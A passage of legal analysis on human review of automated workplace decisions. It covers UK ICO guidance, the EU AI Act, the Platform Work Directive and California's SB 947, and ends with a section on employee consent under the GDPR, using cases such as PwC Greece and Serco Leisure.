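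The criteria apply to each decision about a person, and the ICO does not present them as a complete list. Its guidance uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for what it expects as good practice. The human involvement "must" come before the employer applies the decision to the worker, while the reviewer can still change it. The employer "should" keep a record of how the human took part. An employer that keeps no record is taking a risk, because it may have to prove what its reviewers did, as Uber had to in Amsterdam.

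The ICO uses two workplace examples to show when a decision is solely automated. In the first, a factory's software sets the pay for each shift from productivity data and nobody reviews the result. This decision is solely automated and can be significant. In the second, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO considers the manager's involvement meaningful. Unlike the factory, this employer has someone who looks at the data and could decide against the software's suggestion.

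The lateness example is rather generous to employers, because the manager reviews the data but doesn't have to ask why the employee was late. The father whom the depot's software kept putting on the 5 a.m. shift has an accurate clocking-in record, so a manager who reads only that record will find nothing wrong with the flag. The ICO's fifth criterion covers the factors "on which the decision was based", but under the Dutch regulator's draft, reviewers should also have access to facts that the software lacks.

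When a review follows a solely automated decision, the ICO expects the reviewer to also consider any new evidence the worker provides. The father might therefore get a fuller hearing if software alone issued his warning than if an HR manager had read his record first. The final guidance could fix this by adding the worker's explanation to the criteria.

Employers may also argue that their software makes no decision at all. According to the ICO, a system that only applies a simple rule set by a human is not making a separate decision. Its example is a shop that chooses which payment cards to accept and has a system reject the others. An employer with a fixed scale like the one at JFK8 could likewise argue that whoever wrote the scale decided that 30 idle minutes lead to a written warning, and that the software only adds up the minutes.

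This is probably wrong for idle time, though it would be a convenient way to avoid both the reviewer and the safeguards. Unlike rejecting a type of card, adding up the gaps in a packer's activity evaluates how a person works. A rule that three late arrivals mean a warning is a less clear case, and the ICO's lateness example does not settle it because a manager made the decision in that example.

### Approvers and monitors under the new rules

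The ICO applies its criteria to each decision separately, so whether a decision is solely automated does not depend simply on whether oversight is human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop. A manager who approves all 1,000 warnings without reading them is in the loop, but every decision is still solely automated. If she instead has 24 hours to veto each warning, those she opens and properly considers in time probably have meaningful human involvement, even if she lets them through. Those she never opens are solely automated. She would need to record her reviews, because otherwise the log would show only that the time ran out.

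Ad hoc spot checks are not enough for the ICO, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. A weekly audit comes too late to count. Setting limits in advance probably doesn't count either, since the ICO excludes designing or building a system on the grounds that it happens long before any decision about a real person.

The wording of the Act supports the ICO's view that a veto nobody uses is not enough. For the intelligence services, section 80 treats a decision as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An unused veto would probably count as such an opportunity. Parliament could have given employers the same test but required meaningful human involvement in taking the decision, which suggests that employers must provide more than a chance to step in.

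Automated decisions that a human monitor does not examine are now mostly lawful in Britain, whereas in the EU each would need to fall under one of the exceptions. The employer still needs a lawful basis and the Article 22C safeguards, and must either keep special category data out of the process or meet one of the conditions for using it.

This makes it easier for the depot to use its manager's time well. In the earlier example, 70 undeserved warnings go out each month whether she spends her 33 hours on the 100 most doubtful flags or gives every flag two minutes. If she reviews only the doubtful ones, 50 of the 70 come from the 900 flags she never sees. Those 900 workers have the rights in Article 22C if the warnings count as significant decisions. If 30% of the 50 wrongly warned workers then object successfully, the depot cancels 15 warnings and 55 undeserved ones stand.

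If she approves every flag instead and a court accepts her approvals as meaningful, none of the workers can use Article 22C, so all 70 undeserved warnings stand.

The targeted plan is better only if workers object. If only 10% of the 50 object successfully, 65 undeserved warnings stand. If nobody dares to object, both plans leave 70. Temporary staff who hope for another contract may well keep quiet.

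Dismissal is a harder case because Article 22C allows software to dismiss a packer before a human reviews the decision, and the packer may have no wages during the month or more that the employer can take to respond. Article 22C does not require a hearing before he loses his job, although employment law may.

### What employers meant by human review

The main finding of the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* was that many employers were probably relying on solely automated decisions in hiring, with fewer safeguards than the law requires. Many employers that believe a human makes these decisions may be wrong. The ICO spoke to over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about how they use automated tools in hiring, held a roundtable and commissioned research on public attitudes.

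Most of the employers thought their software only supported decisions. They typically told the ICO that hiring managers had to review candidates' scores on a dashboard and choose by hand who went through to the next stage. But the employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applicants. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

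One of its case studies shows how this can happen unintentionally. Software rates candidates green, amber or red, and the manager can open everyone's answers. She was trained to review all the scores, but she starts with the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though the manager had the information, the authority and the right instructions. An employer that checked only its training materials would not notice the problem.

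The ICO lets employers either ensure meaningful human involvement in every decision about every candidate, or accept that the decisions are solely automated and provide the safeguards. Properly reviewing only the promising candidates does not satisfy the first option. The ICO also expects developers to reconsider how they design and market their tools.

The study is useful but does not prove how common the problem is. The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO states that it did not conduct an audit or investigation. It describes its findings in words such as "most" and "frequently" instead of counting employers. Employers willing to talk to a regulator may be more careful than average, which would mean the problem is worse than the study suggests. On the other hand, the ICO had set out to examine major employers, which receive more applications and so have more reason to hurry than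 a firm with a dozen applicants. The study also covers hiring, where the neglected cases end in rejection. In a disciplinary process, the manager looks at the flagged workers, so the same habit of reading from the top of the list would do less harm.

*Recruitment rewired* gives a reason to distrust surveys in which organisations describe their own oversight. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites a government survey in which only 2% of organisations using AI reported no human oversight. It also cites a finding that 1% of businesses handling digital personal data used automated decision-making in 2024, rising to 10% among large firms. The assessment suggests that this share is low because many systems retain some human involvement. Given *Recruitment rewired*, it seems at least as likely that many businesses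 don't realise their decisions count as automated. In a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, which sells background checks, 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

### The arguments over the change

Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* reports that the government argued the old rules were too complex and that it could remove obstacles while keeping safeguards. Automated decisions can be faster, more consistent and cheaper. The ICO's assessment reports an official estimate that algorithms for detecting benefit fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. It also cites a survey in which 34% of larger firms named regulatory compliance as a main barrier to adopting AI.

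That survey covers AI in general, so it is weak evidence of how many employers the old Article 22 was holding back. The better argument for the reform is that the ban did not ensure careful human decisions. The employers in *Recruitment rewired* were all under the old law when they spoke to the ICO, and many were apparently making solely automated decisions without knowing it. Their candidates would have been better off if the employers had admitted to using software and told them how to object.

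Critics of the bill objected that it took away people's right not to have a computer make significant decisions about them, except where special category data are involved. They also thought Parliament was missing a chance to improve the safeguards, and opposed letting a minister redefine key terms. The public seems to share some of their unease. In a government survey cited by the ICO, 91% of adults were concerned about computers making important decisions without human input.

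Another criticism is that the law encourages token review, because an employer avoids the safeguards if it can pass off a click as meaningful involvement. According to Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*, *Recruitment rewired* shows this kind of review, "inconsistent, superficial or unevenly applied", at organisations that claimed the rules did not apply to them.

Employers do have an incentive to stage sham human reviews, but the reform did not create it and may have reduced it. Under the old ban, an employer without an exception had to involve a human or stop using the software for that decision, so a sham review could let it keep using the software. Now a sham review only lets it avoid the safeguards. Suppose 100 of the depot's 1,000 warned workers ask for a human to look at their case, and each review takes 20 minutes. The manager would spend about 33 hours on these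 reviews, the same as if she spent two minutes approving each of the 1,000 flags. The depot would then gain little by pretending, though it would gain more if it had to explain complicated scores or if many more workers objected.

The reform is more worrying where employers have good reviewers. Suppose the depot had two full-time managers who spent 20 minutes on each of the 1,000 monthly flags and caught 60 of the 100 errors, leaving 40 undeserved warnings a month. The depot can now drop that review and let the software issue all the warnings. If 30 of the 100 wrongly warned workers get theirs cancelled, 70 undeserved warnings stand instead of 40. The employer saves about 300 hours a month, while workers have to find the mistakes themselves, know their rights and be willing to use them against their own employer.

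The law's practical effect will depend on enforcement. The ICO calls *Recruitment rewired* a "call to action" and has asked employers to review their processes in light of it.

### The guidance and the statutory code

The ICO's guidance was still a draft in mid-November 2026, although the consultation had closed on 29 May. In August, Arnold & Porter expected the final version that summer, but the timetable on the ICO's *Technology* page gives winter 2026. The five criteria could still change, but the ICO presents them as a clarification of its long-held position and is unlikely to abandon them.

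The regulator must still prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. Statutory instrument (SI) 2026/425, which imposes this duty, came into force on 12 May 2026, as Digital Watch reported in *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. The instrument places no duty on employers. The code must cover children's data, but the instrument leaves most of the content to the regulator.

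The code will carry more legal weight than the guidance. Arnold & Porter expect that courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, as will the ICO in its enforcement decisions. But it will not bind employers directly. A letter on the instrument, which Beyond the Vote (2026) summarises, describes such codes as "authoritative, non-binding guidance" on existing duties. If the code adopts the five criteria, a dismissed packer whose manager never opened his file could cite them in court, and the employer would have to explain why the manager's approval was still meaningful.

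On 8 October the regulator sought evidence for the code by asking developers, users and experts how they apply data protection law to AI agents, including in automated decisions. Answers were due by 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Arnold & Porter do not expect the code to take effect until 2027.

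## Workplace and AI laws that require monitoring or independent review

Under data protection law, the main question is whether a human took part in a decision. Newer laws on AI and work specify more about what that human must be able to do, and they divide the task between approvers and monitors in different ways. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires people to monitor high-risk systems. The Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, requires monitoring too but reserves the most serious decisions for a human. California's SB 947 requires employers to check a system's output before relying mainly on it to discipline or dismiss anyone. The European Commission has also been drafting a Quality Jobs Act, which would extend some protections to ordinary employees.

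| Law | Who must act | When | Powers | Does it bind yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Overseers whom the employer appoints | While the system is in use | Override an output or stop the system | From 2 December 2027 for employment |
| Platform Work Directive | The platform's staff | Before a suspension or termination, and afterwards if the worker asks for a review | Make, override or correct the decision | National laws were due by 2 December 2026 |
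| Quality Jobs Act (leaked drafts) | A human, for dismissals | Before a dismissal | Unsettled | No |
| SB 947 | A person whom the employer directs to check the output | Before discipline or dismissal based mainly on software | Reject the output, which the employer then cannot use | From 1 July 2027 |

### The AI Act's overseers

The AI Act treats AI as high-risk if employers use it to recruit, promote or dismiss people, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

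Article 14 does not require a human to approve each decision about a worker. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act generally prohibits anyone from acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The EU's lawmakers chose to require monitoring for dismissals rather than a similar confirmation rule.

Article 26 requires an employer that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to suspend the system if its use may present a serious enough risk. The employer must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before it starts using the system at work. The article requires only that workers be informed, so it gives a worker who objects no right to refuse.

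The two duties depend on each other. A developer could give the depot's manager a well-designed button for cancelling a warning, but it would do little good if the director criticised her each time she used it.

Some disciplinary software may fall outside the Act. Its definition of AI covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only follow rules written by people. A model that predicts which packers will become slow is clearly covered, but an employer could argue that a program like the one at JFK8, which adds up idle minutes and applies a fixed scale, is not AI. The GDPR applies to both kinds of software.

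Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to employment from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the date for high-risk systems in employment to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. This law is separate from the proposal to amend the GDPR.

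The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations as reasons for the changes. That is a fair reason to give developers more time, but a less convincing one for employers, who don't need a technical standard to appoint a competent manager or tell workers what software they use. The law also weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations now only have to take measures to support that understanding, although Article 26 still sets a higher standard for overseers.

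Under Article 111, the high-risk rules generally apply to a system already on the market before the new deadline only if its design later changes significantly. A depot that installs its software in 2027 could therefore use it for years without the protections in Articles 14 and 26.

### Can monitoring protect workers better than approval?

Baum and Laux argue that well-implemented monitoring under Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better than the approval that Article 22 of the GDPR seems to demand. On the wording of Article 22, they argue, the test is only whether a human was present when a decision was made, which a "perfunctory gate" can satisfy, while under Article 14 the test is whether the overseer was effective.

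They could be right, because a monitor can remove a cause of error instead of correcting its effects case by case. Suppose that scanner faults cause 40 of the 100 wrong flags at the depot each month. A hurried approver who catches 30% of the errors leaves 70 undeserved warnings a month, or 840 a year. A monitor lets every warning go out in January, notices the pattern, and has the software ignore scanner faults from February. That leaves 100 undeserved warnings in January and 60 in each of the next eleven months, or 760 in total.

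But the two full-time managers in the earlier example, who catch 60% of the errors, would leave only 480 undeserved warnings over the year.

Baum and Laux therefore compare good monitoring with bad approval, openly contrasting a well-prepared overseer with one who rubber-stamps decisions. Yet rubber-stamping does not satisfy Article 22, at least as the EU's regulators and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal have interpreted it. Monitoring can also become a formality if the overseer has a stop button but never looks at the cases. Baum and Laux acknowledge that monitors may find it harder to stay alert, and add that nobody has settled how much an overseer must reduce the risk for the oversight to count as effective. An employer with a weak monitor could exploit that uncertainty.

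With monitoring, the worker loses the assurance that someone will consider his case. If a packer gets an undeserved warning in January, correcting the system in February doesn't help him unless someone also cancels the warning. Article 14 of the AI Act does not give him a right to a hearing, because it is about how developers design their systems. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, even if a human made the final decision. This could help the packer dispute the warning, but it does not oblige anyone to reconsider it.

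The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so EU workers do not have to accept monitoring in place of approval. The depot would still need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR for any significant warning that nobody examined.

The depot could also keep its hurried approver and add the monitor. If the approver still caught 30% of the errors, 70 undeserved warnings would go out in January and 42 in each later month. The year's total would be 532, not far above the 480 with two careful managers, and review would take far fewer hours. Baum and Laux have a good argument for adding Article 14's monitoring to Article 22, but a much weaker one for replacing approval with monitoring.

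### What platform workers get

The Platform Work Directive protects people who work through digital labour platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, including the self-employed. Article 10 requires platforms to oversee their automated systems. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate the effects of individual decisions that the systems take or support, and must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. The people who carry out the oversight and evaluation need the competence, training and authority to override decisions.

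Article 10 also protects these overseers from dismissal and discipline for doing their job, which includes overriding decisions. This addresses one reason reviewers approve bad decisions. A platform that banned overrides, as some managers in Poland's employment offices did, would break the rules on overseers' authority.

The strictest rule, Article 10(5), requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other equally harmful decision. This puts a human in the loop, with no exception for workers who consent to automated decisions. Article 10(5) does not say how carefully the human must review the case, so a platform could argue that an employee who clicks "suspend" has taken the decision. A court would probably reject that argument if the employee had no real influence on the result, as the Amsterdam judges did in Uber's case.

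Article 11 adds rights that workers can use themselves. A courier can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated decision-making system made or supported, and discuss the decision with a contact person. If the platform suspends his account, it must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. He can then request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed his rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate him.

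The GDPR's right to human intervention applies only to decisions that are solely automated. The words "or supported" extend the Directive's right to review to decisions a human made with the help of an automated system. A courier can therefore request a review of such a decision, and the platform cannot avoid it by arguing over how much its staff contributed.

The Directive therefore requires platforms to have a human decide on account suspensions and terminations, and to provide a later review. In the earlier depot example, this combination cut undeserved warnings from 70 to 49.

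Two weeks is still a long time for a courier with no income, but it is much shorter than the roughly three years the Uber drivers spent in dispute. If the platform refuses to correct its mistake, the courier could still have to go to court.

The Directive binds governments, which had until 2 December 2026 to pass national laws to carry it out. In a country that has missed the deadline, a courier generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company, but the courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

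The Directive does not cover the depot's own employees, because they do not work through a platform. It might cover a casual packer who gets shifts there through a staffing app, in which case two people on the same packing line could have different rights after the same mistake.

### The Quality Jobs Act

In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue that the GDPR, the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive each protect workers but together still do not cover every algorithmic management tool in conventional employment. In a survey they cite, 42% of EU employers already used AI for staffing decisions, although nearly half distrusted it for that purpose. Aloisi and De Stefano want the Quality Jobs Act to guarantee independent human review, require risk assessments, and keep employers responsible for software they buy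 from others.

As of 9 December 2026, the Commission had not formally proposed the Act. *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal was due on 15 December. *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (Euronews, 2026) reported that a leaked draft would ban algorithms from dismissing workers. The draft would also let unions request reviews of flawed systems, with compensation for harm.

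The wording was still changing. Stanciuc describes three undated drafts seen by Politico, only two of which contained safety exemptions from a ban on using AI to analyse workers' brain data. Another leaked version would let national governments permit such analysis for specific purposes, such as tracking fatigue in high-risk settings. The AI Act already bans using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. These bans differ from human oversight requirements because adding a reviewer does not make the forbidden practice lawful.

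A ban on automated dismissal would be an improvement for the depot's packers, since Article 22 has exceptions and the proposed ban might not. But its effect would depend largely on whether it also covered the decisions that lead to a dismissal. At JFK8, a final warning brings a worker much closer to dismissal. If software could still issue that warning alone, the human who decided on the dismissal would start from a record that no human had checked. She might correctly conclude that company policy required dismissal, even though an earlier warning was wrong.

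After the Commission proposes the Act, the European Parliament and the Council must agree on a text. One draft would make member states responsible for keeping algorithmic management proportionate, which suggests that employers would also have to wait for national laws.

### California's requirement to corroborate

California has gone further than the EU's drafts in that its rule, SB 947, is already law and covers discipline as well as dismissal. Before the governor signed the bill, the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, said it would be the first law of its kind in the United States (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026).

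From 1 July 2027, *SB 947*, as enacted (GovBuddy, 2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use output that it cannot corroborate or that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

This rule requires human-in-the-loop oversight in which the reviewer must corroborate the output, by finding a reason to believe it, before the employer can use it. A signature is not enough, because it shows only that someone agreed to the decision. This makes it harder for an employer to satisfy the rule by approving a queue of warnings unread, at least if someone later asks to see what supported them.

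The protection depends on where the reviewer gets that support. Suppose again that 40 of the depot's 100 wrong flags come from scanner faults, which show up in the scanner log. The other 60 concern packers who stopped for a good reason that the log does not record, such as helping a colleague. A perfect reviewer who looks only at the log can find the 40 faults, but she will wrongly confirm the other 60 flags because the idle minutes are real. To catch those 60 errors, she needs evidence from outside the system, such as an interview with the packer or his supervisor.

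SB 947 lets a reviewer corroborate the decision with the data behind the system's output or "other relevant corroborating or supporting information", such as performance evaluations, work product or witness interviews, so she does not have to look for evidence beyond the system's own data. An earlier, stricter version required "an independent investigation" and the compilation of supporting information, according to a committee analysis by the California Legislature. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) compares the versions and shows that the final amendment removed that duty and added the option of using the system's own data. LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026) dates the amendment to 21 August, ten days before the bill's final passage.

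Some employers may do more than the law requires. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a briefing for employers, correctly reports that a reviewer can use the system's own data, but then says the reviewer will need to look at evaluations, personnel files and interviews. The law lists these only as examples, but following the firm's advice would protect workers better than meeting the legal minimum.

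Outside evidence is not always independent, either. A personnel file counts as supporting information, but the depot's files contain earlier automated warnings. If the reviewer cites the previous three warnings to support a fourth, the same mistake may have produced all four. A supervisor's evaluation has a similar weakness if the supervisor based it on the scores.

The August amendment narrowed the law in other ways. Earlier versions also covered independent contractors and the deactivation of their accounts, but the enacted law covers only employees. Workers lost the right to a copy of the data used against them and the supporting evidence, and an employee can now request only a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data. The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the output, but it does not have to explain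 how the human did so. A packer who received this notice would know that someone had confirmed his 22 idle minutes, but might not know whether that person had asked anyone about the broken lift.

Enforcement is the law's other weak point. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it, but the legislature removed an earlier provision that let workers sue. The penalty is $500 per violation. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, skipping a 20-minute check saves the employer about $13. Leaving aside damages and legal fees, the employer would save money overall if fewer than about one in 38 skipped checks led to a penalty.

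The burden of proof helps to balance this. Once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system to discipline an employee, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is close to what the Amsterdam court demanded of Uber, and it gives employers a reason to keep records. However, the burden shifts for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", a phrase left over from the earlier version, so an employer might argue that it does not shift for a dismissal. That argument looks weak, since the same sentence requires proof about the "disciplinary or termination decision".

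### The scoring continues

The main objection to SB 947 is that it does not require employers to correct software that produces misleading outputs. A reviewer may clear a packer in March because he was helping a colleague, but the software can flag him for the same thing in April. The employer cannot use a misleading output to punish him, but the law's rules on corroboration apply only to discipline and dismissal, so the employer could still use his low score to give him worse shifts.

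Even accurate scores can harm workers. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with data protection rules while setting unreasonable targets and putting workers under excessive pressure. If the depot allows so few idle minutes that packers skip toilet breaks, a reviewer can confirm that every flag is correct but has no duty to question the target itself.

Corroboration could plausibly give employers a reason to fix software errors that waste a reviewer's time. The depot would have to pay someone to investigate 100 wrong flags a month, and would save that time by fixing the scanner faults. Corroboration is much less likely to give employers a reason to relax a harsh target, because stricter targets may raise output, or to fix errors that the reviewer "confirms" from the same faulty data.

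The European laws address this objection more directly. Under the AI Act, an employer must suspend a high-risk system if its use may present a serious enough risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Platform Work Directive requires a platform to change its system, or stop using it where appropriate, if decisions have infringed workers' rights. Both laws still leave the employer to judge its own software first, and it has little reason to be strict if it profits from a harsh target.

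## When the law accepts a worker's consent

An employer might ask its workers to consent to software making significant decisions alone, instead of paying someone to review each case. The GDPR allows this in principle, but few employers can meet its conditions for valid consent.

### What counts as consent

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or another clear action. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) explain each part of the definition.

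Consent is freely given only if the person has a real choice. It is invalid if they feel compelled to agree or would suffer for refusing. Under Recital 43 in the GDPR's preamble, consent is presumed not to be free if a contract is conditional on it even though the data is not needed for that contract. A company cannot defend such consent by saying that its customers could go to a competitor, because their freedom would then depend on what other companies offer. By the same reasoning, the depot could not defend its form by saying that packers could work at the warehouse across the road.

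Consent is specific if it covers a stated purpose, and a new purpose needs new consent. In the EDPB's example, a cable television company has its subscribers' consent to recommend films based on their viewing habits. It must ask them again before it lets advertisers use the same data. If the depot's packers had agreed to scanner tracking for finding lost parcels, the depot could not rely on that consent to count their idle minutes.

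For consent to be informed, people need to know at least who will use their data, which data they will use and for what purpose, and that consent can be withdrawn. They also need to know if software will make significant decisions about them. The request must use plain language and be separate from other terms. A declaration that begins "I know that" does not count as consent, because knowing about something is different from agreeing to it.

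Unambiguous consent requires an active step, so silence and pre-ticked boxes are not enough. A worker also cannot use the same signature to accept a contract and consent to the use of her data.

Under Article 7, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The EDPB gives the example of a music festival that breaks this rule by letting ticket buyers accept marketing with one click but making them phone a call centre in business hours to stop it. Withdrawal must also be free of charge. Once someone withdraws consent, the organisation must stop using their data for the purpose they had agreed to, although its earlier use remains lawful.

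The controller has to prove all of this. It needs a record of who agreed, when, and what they knew at the time, and it must be able to show that they could have refused.

Consent must also be explicit for significant decisions that are solely automated and for some other uses of data. "Explicit" describes how a person expresses consent, and a signed statement, an email or a recorded phone call can be enough. Explicit consent must still meet all the ordinary conditions, because a packer who would lose his job by refusing can sign an explicit statement.

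### Can a worker refuse?

European regulators doubted that workers could freely consent long before the GDPR. In its *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* (2017), the Article 29 Working Party, which the EDPB later replaced, repeated its position since 2001 that employees can seldom "freely give, refuse or revoke consent" because they depend on their employer. Consent is invalid if refusing carries a real or potential disadvantage, and the Working Party considered such a disadvantage highly probable when an employer tracks workers' behaviour over time.

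A worker does not have to show that the depot ever punished anyone for refusing, because a potential disadvantage is enough. The opinion also covers freelancers, so a delivery company cannot argue that its couriers are free to refuse because they have no employment contract.

The EDPB took the same view in 2020. It doubted that employees could respond freely if their employer asked them to consent to cameras or assessment forms, and concluded that consent "cannot and should not" be the lawful basis for most uses of data at work. But it accepted that employees can consent in exceptional circumstances, when neither agreeing nor refusing has any adverse consequences for them.

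The EDPB gives the example of a film crew that will be shooting in part of an office. The employer asks the people who sit there whether they mind appearing in the background. Anyone who does mind gets an equivalent desk elsewhere until filming ends and is not penalized.

The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, gives similar examples, such as staff discount schemes, birthday celebrations and photos on the company's website. It advises employers to rely on consent only for activities that are neutral for both sides. In these cases the employer can get what it wants even if some people refuse, and has little reason to hold a refusal against them. Monitoring for slow work is different because the employer wants everyone's figures, and may suspect that a packer who asks to be left out has something to hide.

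### The PwC case

The Greek business services branch of the accounting and consulting firm PwC had its employees sign a "Statement of Acceptance of Terms of Personal Data Processing", according to Bloomberg Law's *PwC's Data Practices Rejected in GDPR Rebuke* (2019). After a complaint, Greece's data protection authority investigated and fined the company €150,000, about 0.36% of its annual turnover (Hellenic DPA, 2019).

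The authority held that employees' consent cannot be considered freely given because the two sides are so clearly unequal. Read literally, this would make consent invalid even in the case of the film crew. But PwC also made the mistake of relying on consent it did not need. It used the data to carry out employment contracts, meet its legal duties and run the business, and each of these purposes had its own lawful basis.

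The Hellenic DPA considered it unfair for PwC to ask employees for unnecessary consent, because this gave them a false impression of their position. Employees who believe that the processing is based on their consent also believe that they can stop it by withdrawing that consent, but PwC could hardly have stopped, since it needed their data to pay them.

An employee's rights also depend on the real legal basis for processing her data, which PwC had never told her. Under Recital 69 of the GDPR, she can object when an organisation relies on its legitimate interests, and the organisation must then show that it has compelling reasons to continue. An employee who thought she had consented would be unlikely to look for this right.

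PwC also had employees acknowledge in the statement that the data the company held were relevant and appropriate for their employment. The authority found that PwC had shifted its own burden of proof onto its staff. A similar sentence on the depot's form, such as "I accept that this monitoring is necessary", would be just as useless to the employer. A new packer cannot know whether the monitoring is necessary, and the depot is responsible for proving that it is.

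### Face scans at Serco Leisure

Workers' inability to refuse also mattered in a British case where the employer never relied on consent. On 23 February 2024, the ICO (2024) announced that it had ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to record workers' attendance. The order also covered seven community trusts and Serco's Jersey company. All of them had three months to stop and to destroy the biometric data they had no legal duty to keep.

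According to the ICO's *Enforcement Notice* (2024), Serco claimed that scanning workers' biometric data to record attendance was necessary for its employment contracts and its legitimate interests. The law sets an extra condition for using biometric data, and Serco cited its duties under employment law to meet it. Serco argued that staff had abused sign-in sheets and shared ID cards, and that only biometrics could prevent this. But it had no figures on how many people did so, and could not explain why it had not disciplined them instead. The ICO concluded that the scans were unnecessary because cards, fobs or sign-in sheets could record attendance less intrusively.

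The imbalance of power mattered because workers can object when an employer relies on legitimate interests. Serco told the ICO that it would consider an alternative for anyone who raised concerns. But it warned staff in its written procedure that refusing to enrol could lead to disciplinary action. When one person complained, Serco offered a meeting with the software supplier and confirmed that the person would have to use the system on returning to work. The ICO thought that employees might not have felt able to object even if Serco had told them they could.

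An employer does not solve the problem by choosing a different lawful basis, because a worker who is afraid to refuse consent may be just as afraid to object afterwards.

The system affected 2,283 people at 38 sites and had made about seven million scans. Serco and the ICO had each received one complaint. The investigation began only because an ICO employee happened to see a scanner in use at one of the centres. Most of Serco's staff may not have minded, but the small number of complaints is weak evidence of that, because under the procedure they could be disciplined for refusing.

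The ICO published guidance on biometric recognition on the day it announced the order. According to *The ICO Continues to Clamp Down on the Use of Biometric Recognition*, a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block, the guidance describes explicit consent as probably the most suitable condition for using biometric data, but hard for employers to obtain validly. To rely on consent, Serco would have had to offer everyone a real alternative, such as a fob, without penalising those who chose it.

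That would have defeated Serco's purpose, because anyone who wanted a colleague to clock in for them could have refused the scan and asked for a fob. Consent is a poor basis for any system meant to catch people breaking the rules, because those people can decline.

### Job candidates

A job candidate does not yet depend on the employer for wages, but the employer can turn her down without much explanation. *Lawful basis*, a chapter of the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, reports that most of the employers the regulator spoke to relied on either contract or candidates' consent. The ICO told them that consent was unlikely to be suitable at most stages of recruitment, because candidates may fear that refusing will end their application. Their consent may also not be specific and informed, because they may not understand a complex system well enough or have enough time to read about it.

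One of the ICO's case studies describes an employer that uses behavioural assessments to choose whom to interview. The employer offers candidates a "not consenting" option, but anyone who selects it must email a reason, and the recruitment team then phones to discuss it. The employer also doesn't explain what data the assessment collects or that candidates can withdraw. The ICO found this consent invalid and noted that nobody has to give a reason for refusing. A candidate who wants the job is unlikely to refuse if she has to explain her objection to the recruiters.

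The ICO suggests that consent may be more appropriate in narrow situations, such as hiring for a specialist role in which employers routinely use automated tests of particular skills. This example is not very convincing, because a test that every employer in the field uses is harder to refuse, even if candidates expect it. The ICO gives better advice when it suggests that employers could offer a clear alternative without an automated decision and make sure that candidates who choose it are not disadvantaged.

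British employers lose little by not relying on consent, because the ICO considers legitimate interests the most suitable lawful basis for most automated hiring decisions that use no special category data.

### Germany's rule on shared interests

German law is more explicit about when a worker's consent can be free. Section 26(2) of the Federal Data Protection Act (English version in DSGVO-Portal's *Data processing for employment-related purposes*) requires anyone assessing consent to consider the worker's dependence and the circumstances in which they agreed. Consent may be free in particular if it brings the worker a legal or economic advantage, or if worker and employer pursue the same interests. It must normally be given in writing or electronically, and the employer must explain the purpose of the data processing and the right to withdraw consent. The rule also covers job applicants.

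*Data protection for employees under German law*, a guide by the law firm activeMind.legal, gives safety at work as an example of a shared interest. Suppose the depot offers location alarms to packers who work alone in a cold store. The depot and the packers both want help to arrive quickly if someone collapses. They do not share an interest in automated warnings, because the depot wants to catch slow work and the packers want clean records. If the depot began using the alarms' location data to count idle minutes, the packers' consent would not cover this new purpose.

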